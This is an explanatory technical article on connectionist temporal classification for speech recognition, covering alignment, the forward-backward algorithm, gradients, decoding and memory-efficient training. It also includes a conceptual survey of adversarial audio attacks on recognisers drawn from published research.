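# Connectionist temporal classification in speech recognition and its role in adversarial audio attacks

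## What makes speech hard to label, and what counts as an attack on a recogniser?

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a method for training a neural network to turn a long sequence into a shorter one when nobody knows which parts of the two sequences correspond. Alex Graves and colleagues introduced it in 2006. Its best-known use is speech recognition, where the long sequence is audio and the short one is text. CTC is a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the network's output fits the correct transcript. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small.

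The formula works just as well with a wrong transcript as with the right one. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the CTC loss to compute faint noise that made a speech recogniser output sentences they chose. Research on attacking and defending recognisers has followed.

### From sound wave to text

Suppose someone says the word "dinner" in a quarter of a second, the average length of a word in natural English conversation according to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). A microphone turns the changing air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage, typically 16,000 times a second. At that rate, the word becomes a list of 4,000 whole numbers, each from −32,768 to 32,767.

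One such number gives almost no information about which sound the speaker was making, so most recognisers summarise many at a time. Software slides a window of about 25 milliseconds along the list in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the sound's energy in each of, say, 80 frequency bands. That gives about 25 summaries for "dinner". The encoder, the part of the recogniser that turns audio into one vector per frame, usually shortens the sequence again. In OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, it halves the sequence to one vector every 20 milliseconds. HuBERT, an encoder that learns mostly from untranscribed speech, takes in the raw samples instead of frequency summaries, but it also produces one vector every 20 milliseconds. DeepSpeech, the CTC recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, has the same rate of 50 frames a second.

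Engineers use "frame" loosely for a slice at any of these stages. For labelling, a frame is a slice for which the network gives one set of probabilities, and "dinner" spans about 12 frames.

For each frame the output layer computes one score per label. A version of HuBERT fitted to English has 29 labels, the 26 letters and a few extra characters. A function known as softmax then converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

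$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. A frame from the middle of the *n* in "dinner" might get 0.90 for *n* and 0.06 for *m*, with the remaining 0.04 spread over the other labels.

The simplest way to produce text is to take the most probable label in each frame and merge the repeats, but this loses double letters. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the problem with the word "dinner". Twelve frames might read d i i n n n n n e r r r, which merges into "diner". CTC adds an extra label, the blank, which can stand between the two *n*'s so that merging leaves both in place.

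### The alignment problem

A network learns its probabilities from labelled examples, and the labels available for speech are transcripts. LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of over 1,000 hours of audiobook readings, matches text to audio only sentence by sentence. The transcript gives the words in order but not when each one began and ended. To train a network frame by frame, someone would have to label every 20 milliseconds of audio.

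Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, considers two obvious ways to match audio to the characters in its transcript. A fixed rule, such as ten slices of audio per character, fails because people speak at different speeds and each person's speed varies. Having people mark the position of each character by hand would produce good training data, but it takes far too long for a collection of any reasonable size.

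Trying every possible alignment looks no better. The 12 frames can be divided among the six letters of "dinner" in 462 ways if the letters stay in order and each gets at least one frame. Five seconds of conversation at the average rate has 250 frames and about 120 characters, counting spaces, which gives more than $10^{70}$ ways.

The right alignment can also be uncertain. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "knife". Each of the word's three sounds occupies a stretch of audio, but no one can say which frames belong to the silent *k*. For a recogniser that writes letters, part of the missing timing information may therefore not exist.

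### How older systems supplied the timings

For decades the standard solution was the hidden Markov model. It treats the audio as the observed output of a sequence of hidden states, one per frame, with each state standing for a speech sound or part of one. The model gives the probability that one state follows another and the probability that a state produces a given frame of sound. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM seem to have applied such models to speech independently around 1972, and by the 1990s the models dominated the field.

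A pronunciation dictionary connected the model to the transcript. It listed "knife" as the three sounds *n*, *ay* and *f*, so that a written sentence became a chain of sounds and then a chain of states. Once the chain is fixed, only the time the speaker stays in each state is unknown, and a search procedure can find the most probable timing without trying every possibility. Fitting known words to audio in this way is called forced alignment.

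Forced alignment requires a model that has itself been trained on alignments. Engineers got round this by training in several stages. A crude early model produced rough timings, a better model learned from those and produced better timings, and so on. When neural networks came into these systems, they were added at the last stage. Lecture slides from Stanford's *ASR with neural nets* describe the usual recipe, in which the network learns to classify each frame separately, and the label for each frame comes from forced alignment and is therefore an older model's guess about timing.

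By 2012 such hybrids were more accurate than the purely statistical systems before them, but the number of separately built parts was a drawback. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that pronunciation dictionaries are often expensive to make and can introduce errors, for instance when people pronounce a word differently from its entry. They also describe later hidden Markov systems that trained without prior alignments, so the field used the staged procedure more from habit than necessity.

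Forced alignment is still a separate task because speech synthesis and language documentation need the durations of sounds. *The taste of IPA* (2023) lists three programs based on hidden Markov models among the most popular aligners of the time, although neural aligners usually did better.

### What a gradient can change

CTC instead scores the network on the whole transcript by adding up the probability of every alignment that would produce it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that total, so it is about 0.1 if the network gives the right transcript a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

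To reduce the loss one has to know which way to turn each of the network's millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. The gradient supplies this. It is a list of slopes, one per number, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction and repeats with other recordings. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on audio $x$, $y$ for the correct transcript, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. One step of training is then

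$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

The loss depends on the audio as well as on the weights, so it has slopes with respect to the audio too. The quarter-second of "dinner" offers 4,000 numbers to adjust. An attacker who wants the transcript $t$ can freeze the weights and change the samples:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta \, \nabla_x \, L(f_\theta(x), t)$$

Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018), describes the attack as a variation on ordinary training that holds the model fixed and changes the audio instead. A real attack must also limit how much the audio samples change, since otherwise the result could be a loud recording of something else.

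The second formula works only if the gradient of the loss can be computed with respect to the individual samples. DeepSpeech first converts the samples into frequency summaries, and earlier researchers had found it difficult to pass a gradient through that step. Carlini and Wagner did so, which let them adjust the waveform directly.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For speech, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a waveform of the same length, to a recording $x$. The sum $x + \delta$ should sound like $x$ to a person but produce a different transcript.

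How much an attack must change the transcript depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript. Such attacks can help somebody who wants to spoil transcription altogether, for example to keep a conversation out of a searchable archive. Carlini and Wagner underrated this use. They thought untargeted attacks usually uninteresting for speech, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an adversary. A targeted attack must produce a transcript the attacker chose beforehand. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the output matched the target in every character.

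Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities to classify attacks on machine learning. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient above. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't get the weights, which is the case with most commercial services. The attacker may instead send the target model many recordings and learn from its outputs, or build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target.

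Attacks also differ in how the audio reaches the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner fed their altered files directly into it. Playing a file through a loudspeaker to a microphone across the room changes the samples, so a perturbation tuned to their exact values may no longer work.

Adversarial examples are often discussed alongside two other ways of abusing voice systems, inaudible commands and cloned voices. Inaudible commands, such as those of the 2017 DolphinAttack, carry ordinary speech on ultrasound. People cannot hear it, but imperfections in the microphone's electronics turn it back into an ordinary speech signal, which the recogniser transcribes correctly. A cloned voice is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. The recogniser transcribes it correctly too, but it deceives a human listener or a system that checks who is speaking. An adversarial example makes the transcript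 itself wrong by exploiting the function that the recogniser learned in training, so CTC matters to this kind of attack and has little to do with the other two.

Some attacks do not fit neatly into these categories. In 2016, researchers demonstrated "hidden voice commands", sounds synthesised from scratch that a recogniser transcribes as speech but people have trouble understanding. These sounds exploit the learned function, but there is no original recording for them to resemble.

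### Scoring the transcript

The usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). One finds the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separates the output from a reference text, and divides by the number of words in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = 100\% \times \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In studies of attacks, the reference can be either what the speaker said, such as "we ate dinner at home", or what the attacker wanted the recogniser to output, such as "please call my sister now".

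| Recogniser's output | WER against the speech | WER against the target |
|---|---|---|
| we ate dinner at home | 0% | 100% |
| we hate dinner at rome | 40% | 100% |
| please call my sister | 100% | 20% |
| please call my sister now | 100% | 0% |

A high figure in the middle column means that the attack did damage, while a low figure in the right-hand column means that it worked. The third row would count as a failure under Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule, even though its WER against the target is only 20%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. If the speaker had said only "yes", the last output would have a WER of 500% against the speech.

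The middle column also needs a baseline. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates from around 2023 and 2024 for unaltered recordings: 1.4% on the cleaner LibriSpeech audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. An attack that raised the WER to 30% would therefore have a large effect on the audiobooks but hardly any on the dinner parties.

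Scoring conventions can also affect whether a change counts as an error. Zhang's example of an untargeted attack changes "I'm taking a walk" to "I am taking a walk". Scoring software commonly treats contractions and their full forms as the same, and would then count no error.

### Measuring the added noise

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the whole recording with the energy of the whole perturbation, in decibels:

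$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means the perturbation is quieter relative to the speech. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times the energy.

Carlini and Wagner used a different measure, which looks only at the loudest sample of each waveform:

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20 \log_{10} \max_i |\delta_i| - 20 \log_{10} \max_i |x_i|$$

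Here quieter noise gives a more negative number. At −40 dB, the perturbation's highest peak is a hundredth of the speech's.

A $dB_x(\delta)$ of −40 dB does not generally mean an SNR of 40 dB, because $dB_x(\delta)$ compares peaks and SNR compares root-mean-square (RMS) levels. Suppose a speech recording has a peak of 100 and an RMS level of only 10, since speech is full of pauses and soft sounds. A perturbation that is always either +1 or −1 has a $dB_x(\delta)$ of −40 dB but an SNR of 20 dB. If the same perturbation is confined to one sample in every hundred and is zero elsewhere, its peak is unchanged, so $dB_x(\delta)$ is still −40 dB, but the SNR rises to 40 dB. Converting one measure to the other requires the ratio of peak to RMS level for both waveforms, which can't be worked out from a single published average of either measure.

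Neither number measures what a person would notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their distortion measure may not be perfect. SNR is the same for a hiss under a loud vowel and an equally strong hiss in the silence after it, though a listener is much more likely to hear the second.

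## How does CTC train a recogniser without knowing when each sound occurs?

In *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) trained a network on transcripts without timings by adding up the probabilities of every alignment that produces the correct transcript. The method requires an exact rule for determining which alignments produce a given transcript.

### From frame labels to a transcript

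An alignment gives each frame one label, either a letter or the blank, ∅, which means "no output in this frame". To turn an alignment into a transcript, CTC merges neighbouring repeats and then drops the blanks. For example, both a∅ab∅ and ∅aa∅∅abb become "aab". The order matters because dropping the blanks from a∅ab∅ first would bring the two *a*'s together, and merging would then leave "ab".

A doubled letter requires a blank between its copies, as in d i i n n ∅ n n e r r r for "dinner". Graves writes in his 2012 book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* that the original formulation of CTC had no blank. That version could not output double letters, and it forced the network to keep outputting one label until the next began. This is a problem in speech, where pauses and noises often separate words.

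The rule also sets a minimum length for the audio. A transcript needs one frame per letter plus one for each pair of identical neighbours, so "dinner" needs seven. If the recording has fewer frames, no alignment produces the transcript, so its probability is zero and the loss is infinite. *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the loss of such recordings to zero so that they have no effect on training.

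At 50 frames a second, the minimum number of frames is rarely a problem. But an encoder that produced only one vector every 80 milliseconds would leave about three frames for "dinner" spoken in a quarter of a second, too few to spell it letter by letter. Recognisers can avoid this by using labels that cover several letters, such as "din" and "ner", but they then need a longer list of labels.

### The probability of a transcript

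Write $p_t(k)$ for the probability that the network gives to label $k$ in frame $t$. An alignment $\pi$ consists of the labels $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, one for each of the $T$ frames, and its probability is the product of the corresponding frame probabilities:

$$P(\pi \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t)$$

This multiplication assumes that the labels in different frames are independent once the audio $x$ is known. The encoder may use the whole recording to compute each frame's probabilities, but the label chosen in one frame does not affect the probabilities in the next.

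Let $B$ be the function that merges repeats and drops blanks. The probability of a transcript $y$ is the sum over all alignments that $B$ turns into $y$, and the CTC loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi:\, B(\pi) = y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(\pi_t), \qquad L = -\ln P(y \mid x)$$

An example with three frames and the labels *a*, *b* and blank is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

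| Label | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| ∅ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the correct transcript is "ab", five alignments produce it:

| Alignment | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| abb | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.108 |
| ∅ab | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.054 |
| a∅b | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.144 |
| ab∅ | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.054 |

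They add up to 0.468, so the loss is −ln 0.468, or 0.759. The most probable of the five contributes less than a third of the sum.

Three frames and three labels allow 27 alignments, 22 of which produce transcripts other than "ab". The transcripts "a" and "b" each have a probability of 0.192, the empty transcript has 0.036, and five others have a combined probability of 0.112. Since every alignment produces exactly one transcript, the probabilities of all transcripts add up to one, so training that raises the probability of "ab" must lower the probability of at least one other transcript.

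### Summing without listing

Real recordings have far too many alignments to list. Hannun calculates that a transcript of $U$ letters, with no letter doubled, has $\binom{T+U}{T-U}$ alignments over $T$ frames, which is 5 for the example. For "dinner" in twelve frames, allowing blanks raises the number from 462 to 6,188, even though a blank is required between the two *n*'s.

The forward algorithm avoids listing every alignment by merging partial ones. If two partial alignments have reached the same point in the transcript at the same frame, they can continue in the same ways, so the algorithm needs only the sum of their probabilities.

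CTC tracks progress through the transcript by adding a blank before, after and between the letters, so "ab" becomes ∅, a, ∅, b, ∅, with positions numbered 1 to 5. Let $\alpha_t(s)$ be the total probability of all alignments of the first $t$ frames that end at position $s$. The first frame must be at position 1 or 2, since an alignment can begin with a blank or with the first letter. From one frame to the next, an alignment can stay where it is or move forward one position. It can also move forward two positions to skip a blank between two different letters, but not between identical letters, because they would then merge. It can never skip a letter.

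Write $y'_s$ for the label at position $s$ of the lengthened sequence. The rule in symbols is

$$\alpha_t(s) = p_t(y'_s)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-2)\big]$$

where the last term drops out if $y'_s$ is a blank or the same letter as $y'_{s-2}$. Terms for positions before the first are zero. The example gives:

| Position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
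| 1: ∅ | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| 2: a | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.039 |
| 3: ∅ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.153 |
| 4: b | 0 | 0.18 | 0.414 |
| 5: ∅ | 0 | 0 | 0.054 |

An alignment can reach position 4 in frame 3 from *b* (0.18), from the blank before it (0.24) or directly from *a* (0.27). Multiplying the sum of these, 0.69, by the probability of *b* in frame 3, 0.6, gives 0.414. A complete alignment ends on the last letter or on the blank after it, so the probability of the transcript is 0.414 + 0.054 = 0.468, the same as before.

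If the transcript were "aa", the skip from position 2 to position 4 would not be allowed. Only a∅a would then fit into three frames, so the probability would be 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.024.

The table has $T$ columns and $2U + 1$ rows, and each entry takes at most three additions and one multiplication. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to $T$ times the length of the transcript. For five seconds of conversation, with 250 frames and 120 characters, the table has 60,250 entries.

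In practice the numbers in the table become too small for a computer. If an untrained network gives each of 29 labels the same probability, a single alignment of 250 frames has a probability of about $10^{-366}$, which an ordinary floating-point number cannot represent. Graves recommends storing logarithms instead, so that products become sums, and adding two probabilities $a$ and $b$ through the identity

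$$\ln(a+b) = \ln a + \ln\left(1 + e^{\ln b - \ln a}\right)$$

### The soft alignment

The forward table gives the loss, but training also requires the gradient, which depends on how much each label in each frame contributes to the total probability. A second pass, from the last frame to the first, does the other half of this calculation.

Let $\beta_t(s)$ be the total probability of all ways of completing the transcript after frame $t$, starting from position $s$. In the last frame it is 1 for the last two positions, where nothing remains to be done, and 0 elsewhere. For earlier frames,

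$$\beta_t(s) = \sum_{s'} p_{t+1}(y'_{s'})\, \beta_{t+1}(s')$$

where $s'$ runs over the positions that an alignment can reach from $s$ in one step. An alignment at *b* in frame 2 of the example can have *b* or a blank in frame 3, so its $\beta$ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. (In the 2006 paper $\beta_t$ includes frame $t$ itself, so formulas there have an extra division.)

The product $\alpha_t(s)\beta_t(s)$ is the total probability of all complete alignments that pass through position $s$ in frame $t$. In frame 2 it is:

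| Position | α | β | α × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: ∅ | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: a | 0.27 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| 3: ∅ | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| 4: b | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 |
| 5: ∅ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last column again adds up to 0.468. Dividing each entry by that total gives the share of each label in frame 2: 0.346 for *a*, 0.346 for *b* and 0.308 for blank. The share for *a* matches the list of alignments, where the two with *a* in the middle, aab and ∅ab, have probabilities that add up to 0.162, or 0.346 of the total.

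Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021), in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?*, use the name soft alignment for these shares. In general,

$$q_t(k) = \frac{1}{P(y \mid x)} \sum_{s:\, y'_s = k} \alpha_t(s)\,\beta_t(s)$$

Forced alignment, the older method, gives each frame one label and treats that label as certain. CTC's soft alignment instead gives each frame a probability for every label it might have, calculated from the correct transcript and the network's current predictions.

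### The gradient

The gradient turns out to be the difference between the network's probabilities and the soft alignment. Every alignment has exactly one label in frame $t$, so one can sort the alignments by that label and write

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k p_t(k)\, R_t(k)$$

Here $R_t(k)$ collects the probabilities from all the other frames and does not depend on frame $t$. The soft alignment is the share $q_t(k) = p_t(k) R_t(k) / P(y \mid x)$. Differentiating the loss with respect to one frame probability therefore gives

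$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_t(k)} = -\frac{R_t(k)}{P(y \mid x)} = -\frac{q_t(k)}{p_t(k)}$$

The network computes these probabilities from scores $z_{t,k}$, also known as logits, through the softmax function. Raising one score raises the probability of its own label and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial p_t(j)}{\partial z_{t,k}} = p_t(j)\,(\delta_{jk} - p_t(k))$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule,

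$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{t,k}} = -\sum_j \frac{q_t(j)}{p_t(j)}\, p_t(j)\,(\delta_{jk} - p_t(k)) = -q_t(k) + p_t(k)\sum_j q_t(j) = p_t(k) - q_t(k)$$

The last step uses the fact that the shares in a frame add up to one. In frame 2 of the example the result is:

| Label | Predicted p | Soft alignment q | Gradient p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.300 | 0.346 | −0.046 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.346 | −0.046 |
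| ∅ | 0.400 | 0.308 | +0.092 |

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the score of the blank and slightly raises those of *a* and *b*. It raises them equally because the evidence for them in this frame is equal. The adjustment is larger in frame 1, where *a* has a probability of 0.6 but a share of 0.885, giving a gradient of −0.285. The share is so high because four of the five alignments begin with *a* and the fifth is one of the two least probable. Frame 3 mirrors frame 1, with *b* in place of *a*.

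Subtracting the whole gradient directly from the scores once would raise the probability of "ab" from 0.468 to about 0.589 and lower the loss from 0.759 to about 0.529. Training instead passes the gradient back through the network and adjusts the weights, which changes the scores in all frames together.

If someone had labelled the frames by hand, ordinary frame-by-frame training would have the same gradient, except that $q$ would be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. CTC replaces the missing labels with an estimate, which it recomputes at every training step.

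At first, that estimate contains almost no information. Suppose an untrained network gives all three labels a probability of 1/3 in every frame. The five alignments of "ab" are then equally probable, so $q$ can be found by counting them. In frame 1, *a* gets 0.8 because it appears there in four of the five, regardless of the sound. Graves and colleagues plotted the error for one recording at different stages of training. They showed that it depends at first only on the transcript, then concentrates around the network's own predictions, and almost vanishes once the network strongly predicts the correct labels.

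The network applies the same weights to every frame of every recording, so an update that raises the probability of *n* in one frame also raises it in frames that sound similar. Across thousands of recordings, frames that sound like *n* coincide with an *n* in that part of the transcript far more often than with any other particular letter, so the updates in favour of *n* accumulate while the others partly cancel. Once the network gives *n* a higher probability in these frames, alignments that place the letter there gain a larger share of the total probability, and the next soft alignment is sharper.

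The CTC loss does not require labels to appear exactly when the sounds do. In longer recordings, it also favours the blank from the start of training, because the blank fills more frames across the possible alignments than any other label. Zeyer and colleagues connect this advantage with peaky behaviour, the tendency of CTC models to output blank in most frames and each real label in a brief spike.

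### Turning probabilities into text

A trained network still outputs only a table of probabilities. Finding the transcript with the highest $P(y \mid x)$ is called decoding, and Graves knew of no general method that does this exactly with a manageable amount of computation.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable label in each frame, merges repeats and drops blanks. In the three-frame example, it picks a∅b and outputs "ab", which is also the most probable transcript. Greedy decoding always finds the most probable alignment, but that alignment may not produce the most probable transcript.

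Greedy decoding picks the most probable alignment, which may not produce the most probable output. Suppose that in each of two frames the blank (∅) has a probability of 0.6 and *a* has a probability of 0.4. The most probable alignment is ∅∅, at 0.36, so greedy decoding outputs nothing. The alignments aa, a∅ and ∅a have probabilities of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, but all three produce "a", which therefore has a total probability of 0.64. Graves notes that such errors are most likely when the network predicts a label weakly over several frames in a row.

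Beam search can correct these errors. It works through the frames in order, keeping a short list of the most probable beginnings of a transcript, called prefixes. For each prefix, it adds up the probabilities of the alignments that lead to it. After frame 1 of the two-frame example, the list holds the empty prefix at 0.6 and "a" at 0.4. In frame 2, a blank leaves the empty prefix at 0.36. The prefix "a" gets 0.24 from the empty prefix followed by *a*, 0.16 from a repeated *a*, and 0.24 from an *a* followed by a blank. Its total is 0.64, so beam search chooses "a".

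The search has to store two probabilities for each prefix, one for the alignments that end in a blank and one for those that don't. When another *a* follows the prefix "a", the result is "aa" if the previous frame was blank and "a" if it was not. Keeping more prefixes takes more computation but makes the search less likely to discard the best transcript.

The 2006 paper also describes an exact alternative, prefix search, which always extends the most promising prefix and stops when no other prefix could lead to a more probable transcription. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the length of the recording. Graves and colleagues made it practical by cutting the recording wherever the blank had a probability above 99.99% and decoding the pieces separately. This can cause errors if the network weakly predicts the same letter on both sides of a cut.

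On good modern recognisers, a better search on its own improves accuracy only slightly. *FlexCTC* (Grigoryan, Bataev and colleagues, 2025) tested a recogniser with about 115 million parameters, trained on 24,000 hours of English. Greedy decoding and beam search both had a word error rate of 15.09% on MultiMed, a collection of medical speech, and 15.02% on Earnings21, a collection of company earnings calls.

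### Adding a language model

Beam search becomes useful when it can take in information that the network lacks. A language model, trained on text alone, gives the probability of a sequence of words. The search then ranks transcripts by a combined score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln P_{\text{CTC}}(y \mid x) + \lambda \ln P_{\text{LM}}(y) + \mu N(y)$$

$N(y)$ is the number of words or other units in the transcript. The language model multiplies in another probability for each unit, so it favours short transcripts. The last term compensates for this. Engineers choose the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by testing different values on recordings set aside for the purpose.

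Suppose the CTC network gives "we hate dinner at rome" a probability of 0.3 and "we ate dinner at home" 0.2, while the language model considers the second sentence 100 times as probable as the first. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the language model contributes a factor of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ in favour of the second sentence, so the combined odds favour it by almost seven to one. The last term cancels because both sentences have five words.

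In the tests by Grigoryan and colleagues, adding a language model reduced beam search's error rate on the medical speech from 15.09% to 14.00%. Adding a list of phrases to favour, such as technical terms, reduced it further to 13.55%. Greedy decoding improved much less with the same aids, reaching 14.83% at best, because it keeps no alternatives that a language model could rank higher. Beam search with the language model was moderately slower, transcribing about 2,075 seconds of audio per second, against 2,804 for plain greedy decoding.

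A CTC network may be unable to pick out the better transcripts among its own candidates. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, tested this on a recogniser with 22 million parameters and the harder LibriSpeech recordings. Greedy decoding had an error rate of 6.02%. Choosing the best of 16 candidate transcripts drawn for each recording would have lowered it to 4.44%. Eleven methods of choosing among the candidates with the recogniser's own probabilities and internal features brought no statistically significant improvement over greedy decoding.

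Scores from RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, did reduce the error rate on a separate test set, from 5.96% to 5.42% with 128 candidates per recording. The eleven failures come from a single small recogniser, so they don't prove that every CTC network has reached this limit. The gain from RoBERTa is better supported because the same procedure produced significant improvements in 11 of 13 conditions, which covered a second recogniser, other kinds of speech and added noise.

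Adding a language model can also increase errors, as happened when Graves added a model of which speech sound tends to follow which. CTC networks learn common pairs and triples of labels from their training transcripts, even though the formula treats frames as independent. Graves attributes the extra errors to the added model distorting what the network had already learned. Knowledge about whole words and longer stretches of text does not cause this distortion.

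### The memory cost of many labels

The examples so far have few labels, but a recogniser can use word pieces or whole words instead of letters. Developers who turn a large language model into a recogniser have a particular reason to use these larger units, because the model already has an output layer for its own vocabulary. In the Qwen3 models that Yang and colleagues used, this layer has 151,936 labels.

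Standard CTC software stores a score for every label in every frame. Training usually processes many recordings at once, and a batch of 160 recordings with 100 frames each has 16,000 frames. With 29 labels, that makes 464,000 scores, which take up very little memory. With 180,000 labels, it makes 2.88 billion scores, which take up 10.7 GiB at four bytes each (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). The software needs memory for roughly four arrays of this size because it also stores the log-probabilities and gradients.

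Almost all of this storage is unnecessary. An alignment that produces "ab" contains only *a*, *b* and blank, however many other labels exist. The others affect the loss solely through the softmax, where their scores appear in the sum that makes the probabilities in a frame add up to one. Yang and colleagues separate the two parts:

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \sum_{v} e^{z_{t,v}} \;-\; \ln \sum_{\pi:\, B(\pi) = y} \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,\pi_t}\right)$$

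The first part covers the whole vocabulary but comes to one number per frame. The Pruned CTC method computes this number in blocks of 4,096 labels, adding each block to a running total and then discarding it. The second part involves only the blank and the labels that occur in the batch's transcripts, at most 2,580 in the memory tests with the speech encoder.

Yang and colleagues proved that leaving labels that don't occur in the transcript out of the alignment calculation changes neither the loss nor the gradient. Every label still receives a gradient. For an absent label, $q$ is zero and the gradient is its predicted probability $p$, so training lowers its score. Pruned CTC recomputes these probabilities block by block when it needs them, which saves memory but takes some extra computing time.

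| What they measured | Standard CTC | Pruned CTC | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer and loss, 180,000 labels | 43.0 GiB | 1.29 GiB | 41% |
| Full training step, 180,000 labels | 51.7 GiB | 10.1 GiB | 17% |
| Full step, language model with 8 billion parameters | 56.06 GiB | 34.67 GiB | 7.5% |
| Full step, language model with 14 billion parameters | 72.71 GiB | 52.84 GiB | 5.6% |

The first two rows are for the batch of 16,000 frames. With 32,000 frames and the same 180,000 labels, standard CTC ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor, while a full step with Pruned CTC used 18.2 GiB. The savings are smaller for the language models because the models themselves use most of the remaining memory.

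The "pruning" in the name also refers to an approximation that drops alignments far less probable than the best one. This has little effect on accuracy or memory. In tests on untrained networks, the discarded alignments made up no more than about one part in $10^{11}$ of the total at the setting that Yang and colleagues used, and a version that kept every alignment needed almost the same memory for a full step. Standard CTC and Pruned CTC had identical error rates on LibriSpeech, 2.52% for the cleaner recordings and 6.02% for the harder ones. On GigaSpeech, a collection of 10,000 hours of English, the rates were 11.27% for standard CTC and 11.24% for Pruned CTC.

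The method allowed Yang and colleagues to train language models of up to 32 billion parameters as CTC recognisers. The largest had an error rate of 9.94% on GigaSpeech, compared with 9.41% for a matching model that generates its transcript one token at a time, but it was about ten times as fast because it computes the probabilities for all frames at once.

Pruned CTC is not worth using for short lists of labels. It began to save memory only at between 2,000 and 5,000 labels, and with 500 labels the output layer and loss took about nine times as long as with standard CTC.

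## How did CTC spread, and is it still the standard method?

Graves and colleagues first tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud. TIMIT comes with hand-marked boundaries between the speech sounds, but the CTC network learned only from the order of the sounds. It had to output the right sequence of sounds, drawn from a list of 61. The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra sounds, much as WER does for words.

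| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model, ignoring neighbouring sounds | 38.85% |
| Hidden Markov model, taking neighbouring sounds into account | 35.21% |
| Hybrid of hidden Markov model and neural network | 33.84% |
| Same hybrid, giving short and long sounds equal weight | 31.57% |
| CTC, greedy decoding | 31.47% |
| CTC, prefix search | 30.51% |

The CTC system and the hybrids used the same kind of recurrent network, which passes information from frame to frame, and each had about 114,500 weights, so the comparison is mostly between training methods. CTC beat the best hybrid by only about one percentage point, and with greedy decoding the difference was not statistically significant. The result mattered because CTC did as well as the hybrid without forced alignment or a hidden Markov model.

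### From speech sounds to letters

A recogniser that outputs speech sounds needs a pronunciation dictionary to turn them into words. In *Towards End-To-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves and Jaitly (2014) avoided the need for one by training the network to output text directly.

They also changed the loss. Ordinary CTC looks only at the probability of the correct transcript, so a transcript with one wrong word is no better than complete nonsense. Graves and Jaitly instead minimised the expected error,

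$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \ell(y)$$

where $\ell(y)$ can be any measure of how wrong the transcript $y$ is, including its WER. Suppose the speaker said "we ate dinner at home" and the network gives that sentence a probability of 0.5, "we hate dinner at rome" 0.3 and "please call my sister now" 0.2. Their error rates are 0%, 40% and 100%, so the expected WER is 32%. Moving probability from the third sentence to the second lowers this figure, though it leaves the ordinary CTC loss unchanged.

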